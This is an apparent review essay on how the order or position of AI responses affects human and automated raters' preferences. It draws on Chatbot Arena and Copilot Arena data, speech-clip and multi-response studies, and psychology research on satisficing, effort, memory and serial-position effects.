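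Chatbot Arena is the natural place to look for a precise answer, because it has far more human votes than any other source. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed a release of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, together with two smaller releases. They studied whether a single strength score per model can predict votes between closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. They repeated the main analysis with different treatments of ties, prompts and timing, but their table of these checks doesn't include one for whether a response appeared on the left or the right.

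The main analysis used 1.14 million votes that weren't ties. If the site assigned the sides at random, counting those votes by side would give the first slot's share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. That is precise enough to show whether chat users lean by one point, by four or not at all, which none of the smaller studies can do.

Bakshi and colleagues found that, across the whole release, votes between versions of one model were more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decided votes, although the two models' records against other opponents implied only 60.3%. This has some bearing on position effects because sides were random. If users who saw two very similar answers had often given up and picked a favourite side, those votes would have split evenly and pulled results between closely related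 models towards 50%.

This is evidence against the idea that voters choose by position when two models are nearly identical. It can't rule out a small bias toward one position across all votes, because the records against other opponents would contain the same bias. Chatbot Arena also lets users call a tie, which they did in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Many of the people who saw no difference may therefore have called a tie instead of guessing.

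Many smaller evaluations randomise the order of responses but don't report how order affected the reviewers' choices. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), one reviewer compared each of 30 pairs of stories in random order. The paper reports order sensitivity only for its AI evaluator, whose verdicts on creative quality favoured the same story after a swap in 83.3% of pairs. A human estimate from so few pairs would have been nearly useless by itself, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. But if studies routinely published how often reviewers chose the first story, those counts could be combined.

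### Pairs of speech clips

Speech should be a good place to look for position effects, because listeners can't glance back and forth between two recordings. The best-designed recent experiment, *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect but didn't publish the result. It recruited 654 listeners online. On each trial, a listener heard a customer speak, followed by two identically worded versions of the agent's reply, one after the other. Half of the listeners chose whichever agent sounded more like a real person, and the rest chose whichever they would prefer to talk to.

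The first study compared voices from commercial speech systems, with 455 listeners making 13,649 judgements across 720 comparisons. In the second, 199 other listeners made 5,868 judgements comparing each system with a recording of a human actor. Different listeners heard the two orders of each comparison, so nobody could recognise a reversed pair.

For the first study, Girard and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with two extra terms for order. In simplified form,

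log-odds of choosing the first clip = α₀ + αₗ + (strength of first clip − strength of second clip)

Here α₀ is the lean toward the first clip that listeners share, and αₗ is one listener's additional lean. When two clips are equally good, each wins half the time if α₀ is zero, but the first wins 54% of the time if α₀ is 0.16. The spread of αₗ would show whether individual listeners lean in opposite directions.

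The paper gives neither number. Its order terms protected the comparison between systems, as intended. With over 13,000 judgements, though, the paper could also have estimated the first-slot share to within roughly one percentage point. Until someone publishes those estimates, we can't tell from this balanced experiment whether people prefer the AI voice they hear first or the one they hear last.

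### Sets of up to four responses

Datasets with more than two responses on the screen are common, but they rarely yield usable estimates of position effects. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people around the world and 21 AI models, is the most promising one. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study built on it, reports that 1,500 participants from 75 countries wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models. For each reply, they moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so reading all the replies took little effort.

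*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) identifies 44 cases in which one person rated identical replies in the same set, usually because two related models had produced the same text. There were two copies in 41 cases and three copies in the other three. These cases offer a small test of position effects because the copies are equal in quality, so any difference in score must come from the slot or from noise in the rating. The paper lists the models, the scores and their range, but not the slots. Even with the slots, an analysis could reveal only a very large effect, because the margin of error on a first-slot share is about 15 percentage points with 44 cases.

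Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset in which participants chose their favourite of four responses, has a different problem. According to the codebook in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B wrote the four opening responses in a single output, which the researchers then split into A, B, C and D. Because the model generated each answer with the earlier ones in its context, it may have made the later answers different from them. If the first answer tends to be the most conventional and the last the most unusual, a preference for A could be a preference for conventional answers rather than for the first position. Counting wins by letter can't separate these explanations unless the display shuffled the responses.

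*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers rated AI responses to job tasks, allows an indirect comparison of fixed and random ordering. The first wave of 12,640 ratings used a fixed order, and a later wave of 48,205 used a random one. The researchers estimated how quickly the chance of a score of 7 or more falls as tasks take longer. The slope was −0.361 with the fixed order and −0.243 with the random order, which is about a third flatter. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but the waves took place at different times, and differences in the workers or tasks could have contributed. Adjusting the early ratings moved the slope for all the data only from −0.269 to −0.263, so order mattered little for the study's purposes. The comparison doesn't show how much a response gained from any particular position.

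### How automated judges compare

AI judges vary so much that no single figure represents them. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%, a first-slot share of about 55% if we ignore ties. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found first-slot shares from 11% to 92% across 27 runs, and in the median run position decided 40% of the items. An AI judge of speech in *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis* (2026) favoured the second clip in two-thirds of its verdicts. When a judge had to pick a winner in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, position decided between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Results for longer lists are just as mixed. In *One Worse Image Flips the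 Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reshuffling eight images changed an AI judge's top choice in 62.5% of groups. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.047 between starting place and final rank in 15,000 AI rankings of five responses. The human results fall within the range for AI judges. The artists' average lean was about the same size as the one in *PRIMEAPE*, and the programmers' lean was close to that of the most extreme AI judges.

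### What separates the large effect from the small ones

The human studies with usable numbers differ in what the interface asked people to do:

| Study | Task | First-slot share, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Accept one of two code suggestions, or keep typing | 86% |
| Hong and colleagues | Drag twelve images into order | 55% of pairs kept their starting order |
| Watts and colleagues | Choose an answer or a tie, then explain aloud | No clear lean; at most about 57% |
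| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Score two answers, then state a preference | 47%, possibly because of quality |

In Copilot Arena, programmers compared suggestions as a by-product of writing code. They could take what they needed from the top suggestion and move on, and the interface made that one slightly easier to accept. The artists' and the Indian workers' whole task was to compare responses. No slot was easier to choose than another, and before finishing they had to either sort twelve cards or explain a choice aloud. Position effects seem to be small when the interface makes people look at every response and gives no slot a practical advantage.

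Speed may also explain part of the difference. The programmers took a median of 7 seconds to judge two short pieces of code, or about 3.5 seconds each. The artists spent about 70 seconds on twelve images, or roughly 6 seconds each, and the Indian workers took around five minutes for each judgement. The slower raters showed the small effects, but these studies can't separate the effect of extra time from the effect of having to compare. Expertise is a less convincing explanation, since the programmers were judging suggestions for their own code.

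Asking people to compare material may not prevent position effects when they see it in sequence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges of debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the studies differed in material, participants and pay as well as interface. Copilot Arena could test the most obvious explanation by assigning the Tab key to the bottom suggestion for half of its users and changing nothing else. If the top suggestion's share fell sharply in that group, much of the 86% would be due to the key rather than the position.

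## Why does order matter when the responses are on screen together?

Psychological research on how people choose from menus, shelves and rows of pictures suggests four reasons why position could matter even when responses appear together. Raters may stop at the first acceptable response, choose whichever is easier to select, use position to break near-ties, or expect better responses to be in certain places. All four can result in the same share of raters choosing the first response, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how long raters take and how they rank two responses that are nearly alike.

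### Stopping at the first acceptable response

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing rater reads the first response, decides that it will do, and chooses it without checking whether the second is better. She may have no preference for the first slot itself.

Let a be the probability that she accepts the first response without reading the second against it. The rest of the time she compares the two fairly, and if they are equally good, each wins half of those comparisons. The total for the first slot is then

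First-slot share = a + (1 − a)/2

With a = 0.64, this comes to 0.64 + 0.18, or 82%, the share in Arena's early report on Copilot Arena. The later figure of 86% corresponds to a = 0.72, and a share of 55% corresponds to an a of only 0.10.

The model also applies to unequal pairs. If a response wins a fair comparison with probability q, it wins a + (1 − a)q of the time in the first slot and (1 − a)q in the last. The difference is a for any q, so stopping early produces the same position effect in lopsided pairs as in close ones. This assumes that raters stop equally often at good and bad responses, which is unlikely. If they stop more often at good ones, the effect will be largest when both responses are good, and it could grow as AI models improve.

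In a longer list, a rater can stop after any response. Suppose there are four equally good responses, and she accepts each of the first three with probability 0.2 when she reaches it. If she accepts none of them, she compares all four and is equally likely to pick any of them. She then picks the first, second, third and fourth responses about 33%, 29%, 26% and 13% of the time. She picks the last one least often because she can choose it only if she reads everything.

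In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read pairs of AI responses. The text was blurred, and participants revealed the words by moving the mouse over them. The researchers randomised which response appeared on each side and asked people to read both carefully. In 54% of trials, participants went back to text they had already read, which suggests that many of them were comparing the responses. But they also tended to skip the later parts of responses, so people can stop partway through a response as well as after the first one.

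Participants reread the response they chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting. If so, people may look at a response last because they have already chosen it, and we can't assume that seeing it last led them to choose it.

Eye-movement studies give some support to the idea that people start on the left. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where online workers were looking during 695 side-by-side comparison tasks. Some workers barely read the responses, but on average workers moved through the left one faster than the right. They looked mostly at the opening words of the right response, but on the left they looked mostly around the end of the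 first line and the start of the next ones.

That pattern fits left-to-right reading, but an average over many sessions doesn't show which response each person read first. Webcam estimates are also rough, which is why de Langis and colleagues tracked the mouse instead. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they evaluated AI responses, and found that they read preferred responses differently from non-preferred ones. Reading and choosing are related, but we can't tell from this how much a position effect would shrink if everyone read both responses to the end.

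### Choosing whichever response is easier to select

Small differences in effort affect simpler judgements, so having to press Shift-Tab instead of Tab in Copilot Arena could affect a judgement about code.

In *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions* (2025), Assarioti, van Beers and colleagues asked students to judge whether a cloud of moving dots on a touchscreen was drifting left or right. Students answered by sliding a stylus to a left or right button, one 15.4 cm away and the other 38.5 cm away, and the nearer side changed at random. The researchers varied how many dots moved together and found the level at which each student chose left and right equally often. Moving the nearer button to the other side shifted this level by an average of 9.9 percentage points. Of the 22 students in the analysis, 20 favoured the nearer button. All 23 students in a second task, which involved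 judging which of two striped patches was more upright, also favoured the nearer button.

These students' preference for the nearer button doesn't seem to be limited to guesses. When Assarioti and colleagues gave a new group an extra button for "I don't know", the preference remained and was not significantly smaller. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, people could also give up on a trial, and they still favoured the arm movement that took less effort.

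A difference in effort can bias people's judgements even when they don't notice it. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017) had people report the direction of moving dots by pushing one of two robotic handles. They slowly increased one handle's resistance to 1.8 times the other's. Most participants in the first experiment didn't report noticing, but their judgements still shifted away from the direction with the stiffer handle. In a later experiment, 14 people alternated between pushing a handle and answering aloud. Their balance point shifted by 7.1 points when they used the handles and by 3.0 points when they spoke, although speaking was equally easy for both answers, so the effort had changed how they decided as well as how they moved.

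Assarioti and colleagues also describe a contrary result. The psychologists Manzone and Welsh attached a resistance band to people's hands, so that moving one way obviously took more force, and found no effect on judgements. Participants may have adapted to a difference that never changed, or guessed the purpose of the study and corrected for it. The same could be true in Copilot Arena, where the keys never changed either and every user knew which was which. The laboratory work makes it plausible that Shift-Tab put some people off, but judging a faint drift in a cloud of dots is very different from judging a few lines of code, so we can't use these numbers to estimate the effect of the key.

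### Settling near-ties by place

A rater who finds no important difference between two responses may still have to pick a winner. She could choose at random, but people are bad at this. *Position biases in sequential location selection* notes that people choosing among equivalent places often favour particular positions. Similarly, when people imagine a series of coin tosses, about 80% start with heads. Bar-Hillel and Peer (2014), in *Heads or Tails?*, relate this to the usual order of the phrase "heads or tails".

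Suppose that a rater sees a fraction t of pairs as ties, always gives those to the first slot, and decides the rest on quality. The first-slot share is

First-slot share = t + (1 − t)/2

This is the stopping formula with t in place of a, so a share of 86% could mean that raters stopped early on 72% of pairs, or that they read everything and found 72% of pairs too close to rank. A swap test can't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of rater choose the first slot in both orders.

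If position only settles near-ties, it should have almost no influence when one response is much better and a strong influence when the two are nearly identical. A tie button should also remove most of the effect, since an undecided rater no longer has to rank one above the other. Chatbot Arena has a tie button, and its users often called ties between versions of the same model.

### Expecting better responses first or in the middle

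People who use search engines or bestseller lists learn that the best items usually come first. They could carry that expectation into a comparison where the order is random, and give the first response some credit before reading it.

*First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) tested whether being first is enough to make something more attractive. At a train station in Boston, an experimenter laid two similar pieces of bubblegum on a clipboard, one just after the other, and let each of 207 adults keep one. The experimenter balanced which brand came first and which side it was on. When people had to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% when they could think about it. Everyone saw both pieces before choosing, so stopping at the first piece can't explain the 62%.

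Carney and Banaji conclude that people automatically prefer whatever comes first, and that deliberation can override this preference. The evidence that deliberation overrides it is weaker than it looks, because they tested each group separately instead of comparing the two. The hurried group had 113 people, leaving 94 in the other, and with groups of that size, chance would produce a gap of 11 points or more about one time in nine. In another experiment, 123 people favoured the salesperson or team they had seen first on a timed word-association test, but not in their stated preferences. A vote on an AI response is a stated preference and is rarely made within a second, so these results don't suggest a large effect on votes.

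With three or more options, people often favour the middle. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose one of three faces or paintings:

| Options | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faces or paintings | 26 | 44 | 27 |
| Bad faces or paintings | 23 | 28 | 45 |

Researchers disagree about why people prefer the middle option. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*, a review of choices from ballots, menus and supermarket shelves, tried to explain many conflicting results with a few familiar principles, including that the middle of a shelf is easier to reach. Rodway and colleagues object that the preference also appears on paper and on screens, where reaching hardly matters. In one experiment they cite, people were 60% more likely to choose the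 central product in a three-by-three grid than similar products elsewhere. They argue that people have learned to expect the best items in the middle, which would explain why the preference disappears when all the options are bad. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, which describes a mathematical model of choice, instead attributes the preference to attention, because people look at the middle item more often and so it gets more chances to win a comparison. That doesn't easily explain the results for the bad faces and paintings, where people chose the right-hand item most often.

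Most of this evidence comes from pictures and products, which people can take in at a glance, and text may work differently. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, Bar-Hillel (2019) recalls expecting her student Eran Dayan to find that diners prefer items in the middle of a restaurant menu, but he found the opposite. She concluded that although diners see the whole menu at once, they have to read it item by item, so it works like a sequence, in which the first and last items usually have an advantage.

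Dayan (2011, *Nudge to nobesity II*) gave 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu, with the dishes in different orders. Each student chose one item from each category, and one student would win the meal. Dishes that moved between the middle and the ends of a category received about 56% of their orders when they were at the ends. A Tel Aviv café then alternated between two versions of its menu for 30 days, and the share ordered at the ends was 55% across 951 orders.

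These results don't fit the stopping model, which puts the last slot at a disadvantage. In the student experiment, the top half of each category received 50.5% of the orders and the bottom half 49.5%, so earlier items had no advantage over later ones. But the name of a dish takes a second or two to read, while an AI response can take a minute. Someone who reads a whole menu might not read four long answers, and the effect of stopping early could then outweigh any advantage of being last.

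The menu result may not hold everywhere, either. *Online Food Choices* describes a 2019 study by Reijnen and colleagues in which people who liked a restaurant's cuisine preferred dishes from the middle of its menu. *Position biases in sequential location selection* adds that the advantage of the ends appears mainly in vertical menus. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* reports that Bar-Hillel's framework predicts an advantage for both ends when people have to read the options and aren't trying to outguess anyone. Judging several AI responses fits that description, but the prediction is based on menus, not on AI responses. The dispute hardly matters for ordinary pairwise comparisons, because neither of two responses is in the middle.

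### Which explanation fits the votes on code?

The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Decision times | Similar responses | Three or more slots | Reversed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Choices of the slot read first are quick | Same effect as in other pairs | Later slots do worse | Advantage follows reading order |
| Selection effort | The action adds only a fraction of a second | Larger effect | Easiest slot to select does best | Advantage follows the key or button |
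| Settling near-ties | Choices based on place are slow | Much larger effect | Depends on the rater's habits | Advantage stays in the same place |
| Learned belief | Choices of the trusted slot are quick | Larger effect | First or middle slot does best | Advantage stays until people learn the new layout |

Copilot Arena's timing data allow a partial test. People took a median of 6 seconds when they chose the top suggestion and 9 seconds when they chose the bottom one. Similar suggestions took longer to judge only when people chose the bottom one.

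The stopping model predicts both results. With a = 0.72, 72 of every 100 votes come from people who accept the top suggestion without comparing. The other 28 come from people who compare, and they split evenly between top and bottom. So about 84% of top choices (72 out of 86) involve no comparison, while every bottom choice involves one. Top choices should therefore be faster, and similarity should have little effect on how long they take.

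If people chose the top suggestion to settle near-ties, after comparing the two and finding no difference, they should have taken longer to choose it as the suggestions became more alike. Chi and colleagues found no such trend, which is good evidence that near-ties don't account for most of the 86%. A belief that the top suggestion is better could explain why people chose it faster, because they would need less evidence, but they would still be weighing the two suggestions, so similarity should have slowed them down too.

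The keystroke is harder to rule out. Holding down Shift takes a fraction of a second, so it can't produce a 3-second gap by itself. But a median of 6 seconds shows only that most top choices weren't reflexes. Even if a fifth of them were reflexes, the median would still be 6 seconds if about five-eighths of the others took longer than that. This is plausible, since the median for bottom choices was 9 seconds.

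A person can also read carefully and still be influenced by effort. In the touchscreen experiment, students typically took more than a second to judge the stimulus and less than half a second to reach a button, yet the distance to the buttons changed their answers. An easy key could also encourage people to stop early. If accepting the top suggestion takes one familiar keystroke, a programmer may settle for adequate code when a harder key would have made her look at the alternative. In that case, both effort and early stopping would contribute to the effect, and we can't tell from the timing data how much of the 86% is due to each.

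Reading order alone wouldn't be enough to produce such a large share, because programmers could also reject both suggestions. Suppose that a programmer accepts any suggestion she reads with probability s, and that after rejecting the top one she reads the bottom one with probability r. Out of all acceptances, the top suggestion gets

Top share = 1 / (1 + r(1 − s))

If a programmer accepts one in ten of the suggestions she reads, and always reads the bottom one after passing over the top one, the top suggestion gets only about 53% of acceptances. For that share to reach 86%, the probability that she reads on, r, has to be about 0.18. More than four out of five programmers who passed over the top suggestion would then have ignored the bottom one.

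One result doesn't fit the simple stopping model. If a is the same for every model, the gap between two models should be the same in both slots, at (1 − a) times the difference in how often they win a fair comparison. In Copilot Arena's early figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Gemini Flash was much wider in the bottom slot than in the top one. If votes were spread evenly over the nine models, each had roughly 1,100 votes per slot, and chance would rarely produce such a large mismatch. Either the two models faced different rivals, or programmers were more likely to accept Gemini Flash's suggestions than Sonnet's without comparing. Shorter suggestions might be easier to accept at a glance, for example. Copilot Arena records the length of every suggestion, so its developers could check whether length matters.

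They could also better test all four explanations with the votes they already have, by grouping pairs by similarity and calculating the top share in each group. If the share is about the same in every group, stopping early is the most likely explanation. A share that rises with similarity would point to effort, belief or near-ties.

### Does the favoured side reverse for right-to-left readers?

If people stop at the first acceptable response, readers of Arabic or Hebrew should favour the right-hand response when they start on that side. When one response is above the other, reading direction shouldn't matter. If people favour a response because its key or button is easier to press, they should do so in any language. Habits for settling ties may or may not change with reading direction, depending on whether they come from reading or from something else, such as being right-handed.

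The experiments above don't settle the question. Dayan's student experiment used Hebrew menus, but they listed the dishes vertically, so the results can't show a preference for left or right. The old stocking experiment, in which people strongly preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs, is no clearer. Dayan points out that people also examined that pair last, so the side where people start isn't always the side they favour.

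Rodway and colleagues discuss the possibility that people choose the middle item as a compromise between two opposing biases. Right-handed people might find the right-hand item easier to reach, while their reading habits might draw them to the left. They suggest testing this with left-handed people or across cultures, but note that eye-tracking studies have found that people look at the middle item first, which counts against the idea.

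For AI responses, a good test would have to separate the effect of reading direction from that of page layout. Arabic interfaces are often mirror images of the English ones, with "Response 1" on the right. If Arabic speakers then preferred the right-hand response, the cause could be their reading habits or the label. Researchers could show both Arabic and English speakers "Response 1" on the left in half of the comparisons and on the right in the other half. A preference based on reading habits would stay on the same side, while one based on the label would move with it. Until someone runs such a test, multilingual leaderboards should count left and right wins separately for each language, so that opposite preferences don't cancel out in the total.

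## Why does order matter when the responses are read or heard one after another?

When two short answers fit on one screen, a rater can look at both until she decides. With speech clips, videos or essays that each fill several screens, she has to compare the second response with what she remembers of the first. Chatbot users also have to rely on memory when they ask for a new answer and it replaces the old one. Annotators working through a queue of separate tasks no longer need the previous response, but they may still be thinking about it.

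Some raters will stop at the first acceptable response, as they can with two answers on a screen. But when responses come one after another, order can also affect a rater who gives every response her full attention.

People often regenerate an answer because they dislike it, so the new answer would win more often even if order had no effect. A swap test isn't possible in ordinary use, because the disliked answer has to come first.

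### Comparing a response with a memory

Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, propose that as a memory fades, people's judgement of the item drifts towards the average for its kind. Someone who half remembers an excellent answer thinks of it as fairly good, and a terrible answer comes to seem merely poor. If v is the quality the rater saw, m is the average quality of such responses, and k is the share of her original impression that survives, then

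Remembered quality = m + k(v − m)

Suppose the average is 5 on a ten-point scale and k is 0.8, so a faded impression keeps 80% of its distance from the average. A rater reads two responses that each deserve an 8. By the time she chooses, her impression of the first has fallen to 7.4 while the second is still fresh, so she prefers the second. If both deserve a 2, her impression of the first rises to 2.6 and she prefers that one. People should therefore lean towards the last of several good options and the first of several bad ones. Li and Epley found this pattern in choices among paintings, *American Idol* audition clips, jellybeans and faces.

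Relying on memory can make choices worse as well as biased. Basu and Savani (2017), in *Choosing one at a time?*, found that people made better decisions when they saw the options together than one by one. Readers can reduce the problem by rereading, as many participants in de Langis and colleagues' study did, but listeners have to replay the clip.

### Which response the rater starts from

In 1989, the psychologists Houston, Sherman and Baker proposed that order matters because people compare items in one direction, starting with one item and checking its features against the other's. In a sequence, they usually start with the second item because it is the one in front of them. Shared features cancel out. Features unique to the second item stand out, but nothing prompts the rater to look for features unique to the first.

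Suppose someone asks for a three-day plan for Lisbon, and both responses suggest the same sights. Response 1 adds a rainy-day alternative, and Response 2 adds a list of museums that close on Mondays. The additions are equally useful, but the rater gives features unique to the first response only 60% of the weight given to those unique to the second (an illustrative figure). In another pair, each response has one unique flaw instead. Response 1 recommends a restaurant that has shut down, and Response 2 gives the wrong tram number.

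| Unique features | Value of Response 1 | Value of Response 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strength each | +0.6 | +1 | Response 2 |
| One flaw each | −0.6 | −1 | Response 1 |

In a swap test, position would decide the winner of each pair, but the rater would choose the first response in one pair and the second in the other, despite having the same habit in both.

The wording of the question can change which response people start comparing from. The psychologists Englund and Hellström had people compare printed pairs, such as apple and pear, by choosing a statement that began with the item on the left. People tended to prefer the left item when both were attractive and the right item when both were unattractive, so the item that began the sentence carried more weight. The pattern disappeared in a later experiment in which the answer options used arrows and neither item came first. A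 form that asks whether Response 2 is better than Response 1 could therefore bias people differently from one that asks which response is better.

Asking people for reasons before they judge may also help. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges had college-aged participants list reasons for their feelings about two student-government candidates or two courses before rating them. This reduced the effect of the direction of comparison, apparently because people considered the unique features of both options instead of concentrating on those of the second. The Indian workers in the swap test by Watts and colleagues also explained their choices, but only after making them, so their consistency may have had a different cause.

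### The time-order error

Similar effects occur in much simpler judgements. In 1860, Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of perception, described what psychologists now call the time-order error. When people compare two stimuli presented in succession, they tend to overestimate one relative to the other. Fechner called the error positive when they overestimate the first and negative when they overestimate the second.

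Hellström later proposed a model in which people judge both stimuli against a reference level r, an internal standard that depends partly on what they have recently experienced, and give the two stimuli different weights, s₁ and s₂. For two equal stimuli of value v, leaving out scaling and any constant preference for one slot,

Lean towards the first = (s₁ − s₂)(v − r)

If the second stimulus has more weight, s₁ − s₂ is negative. People then prefer the second when both are above the reference level and the first when both are below it. Fading memory would lower s₁, and starting the comparison from the second stimulus would raise s₂, so both explanations predict the same pattern of choices. In a 1967 experiment with musical excerpts, Koh found that people tended to prefer the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. The effect was stronger when the pair was more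 pleasant or more unpleasant.

This research shows that comparing things in sequence can by itself create a lean, even in someone who is neither lazy nor attached to a particular slot. It doesn't measure how large the lean is for AI responses. Opposite leans in good and bad pairs could also cancel out in the first-slot share. To check, researchers could have other people rate each response alone, and then calculate the share separately for good and bad pairs.

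The speech experiment by Girard and colleagues would be well suited to testing this. If the second clip has more weight, listeners should lean towards it when both voices are pleasant and towards the first clip when both are irritating. The prediction may not hold for items that people see all at once, because the bad faces and paintings that Rodway and colleagues discuss did best on the right, not on the left.

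### When the first option wins and when the last one does

Most experiments on longer sequences involve food, drink or pictures. *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* (Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, 2009) reported a wine tasting with 142 people in Ontario. Participants expected different wines made from one grape variety, but each received the same wine two, three, four or five times. They had about 25 seconds for each sample and 10 seconds between samples, and named their favourite only at the end.

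Since the wine samples were identical, any consistent preference had to come from the order. With two samples, about 70% of people preferred the first. The first also beat the second and third in every longer sequence. With four or five samples, the last one also did well, but only among people who knew a lot about wine, about 30% of whom chose it. The groups were small, and only 32 people tasted two samples, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

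Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that people keep a current favourite and compare each new wine with it. Suppose that every newcomer has a 30% chance of replacing the favourite. The chance of each wine ending up as the final choice is then:

| Number of wines | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
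| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The last wine has to win only one comparison, so its chance of being chosen stays at 30% however many wines there are. The first has to win every comparison, so its chance falls as the sequence gets longer. In this simple version, the last of five wines is more likely to be chosen than the first. Mantonakis and colleagues got a closer fit to their data by assuming that favourites adopted later in the sequence are harder to replace.

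Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned this idea into a formal model and added differences in quality. With probability π, the person keeps her favourite whatever the newcomer is like, a tendency they call inertia. Otherwise she compares the two, and each wins in proportion to its quality Q:

P(newcomer wins) = (1 − π) × Q_new / (Q_new + Q_old)

When quality is equal, this becomes (1 − π)/2, so the 30% in the wine example corresponds to an inertia of 0.4. With no inertia, every newcomer has an even chance, so the last of five options wins 50% of the time and the first about 6%. Canic and Pachur ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings and found no advantage for the first option unless there was inertia.

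The longer the sequence, the more inertia it takes for the first option to beat the last. If all the options are equally good, any inertia gives the first of two an advantage, but inertia has to exceed about 0.45 in a sequence of five and about 0.69 in a sequence of twelve. The same raters could therefore favour the first response in pairwise comparisons and the last in a long sequence. Inertia also can't explain an advantage for the second of two responses. If the advantage in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is a position effect, it must have another cause, such as fading memory.

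In the simulations, differences in quality reduced the last option's advantage and increased the first option's. The further someone gets through a varied sequence, the more likely she is to have already found an option that is hard to beat. Because real AI responses usually differ in quality, a test with identical wines may exaggerate how well the last of several responses would do.

The evidence on expertise does not fit this account well. Canic and Pachur suggest that knowledgeable people have less inertia, which should lead them to favour mainly late options. But when there were only two or three samples, the knowledgeable wine tasters favoured the first wine more strongly than the others did. Only 13 of them tasted two samples and 16 tasted three, so this may have been chance, but it is still too early to assume that expert raters favour later responses.

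The model also leaves out memory. Canic and Pachur proposed testing memory's role by distracting people between the last option and the choice, and Bhui (2022) later ran such a test in *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*. The 112 participants saw five abstract images per trial, each for five seconds, and then chose a favourite. They picked the last image 25% of the time when they chose immediately and 21% of the time after about ten seconds of a letter task. An even split would have been slightly below 20%, because people could also say they had no preference.

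In another experiment with 67 students, Bhui put the letter task between the images. During the first half of the session, the share choosing the first image fell from 25% to 21%, probably because the task stopped students from mentally going over the earlier images. In the second half, only 18% chose the first image even without the task, which Bhui attributes to fatigue. These results suggest that memory affects choices at both ends of a sequence, but people don't simply choose whatever they remember best. The task between images made all of them harder to recognise, not just the first, and the delay at the end had almost no effect on recognition.

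Bhui also suggests why Li and Epley found an advantage only for late options, while Mantonakis and colleagues found one for both early and late options. Li and Epley's participants did other tasks between options, whereas the wine tasters just waited between samples. Evaluation forms might have a similar effect to those tasks. A rater who has to answer several questions about the first speech clip before hearing the second has less chance to go over the first in her mind, so its advantage could shrink.

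People also favour the last option in long sequences at everyday tastings. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* covers 136 tastings of seven whiskies. People rated the last whisky highest and most often named it as their favourite, though alcohol from the earlier whiskies may have contributed. Knowing that an item is the last may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Kind of Chocolate is Best?* describes an experiment in which 52 students rated five chocolates without knowing how many there would be. The researcher, O'Brien, says that people may like something more simply because someone tells them it is the last. A "5 of 5" label on a response gives raters the same information.

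### When judges score each item

Contest juries are more like raters who score every response than like diners who pick a favourite. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that singers in the Eurovision Song Contest scored higher the later they performed. The data included 47 editions of the contest, according to CBS News. Scores given after each performance at the World and European figure skating championships rose in the same way.

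Over the years, some Eurovision juries scored each song right after hearing it, and others waited until every song was over. Fading memory should matter much more in the second case, but the pattern was similar in both. The similarity counts against memory as the whole explanation, although it doesn't conflict with Bhui's result that a distracting delay can weaken the last item's advantage. Bruine de Bruin proposes that under either procedure, judges form their impressions as they go.

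Order may matter because judges need time to learn how to use the scale. A judge who gives the first performer top marks can't score a better one higher. Unkelbach (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argues that judges avoid extreme scores until they know what range to expect, which hurts good performers who appear early and helps bad ones. Gymnastics coaches take advantage of this by sending out their best performer last. If Eurovision juries think most songs are good, this early caution would also make scores rise with position.

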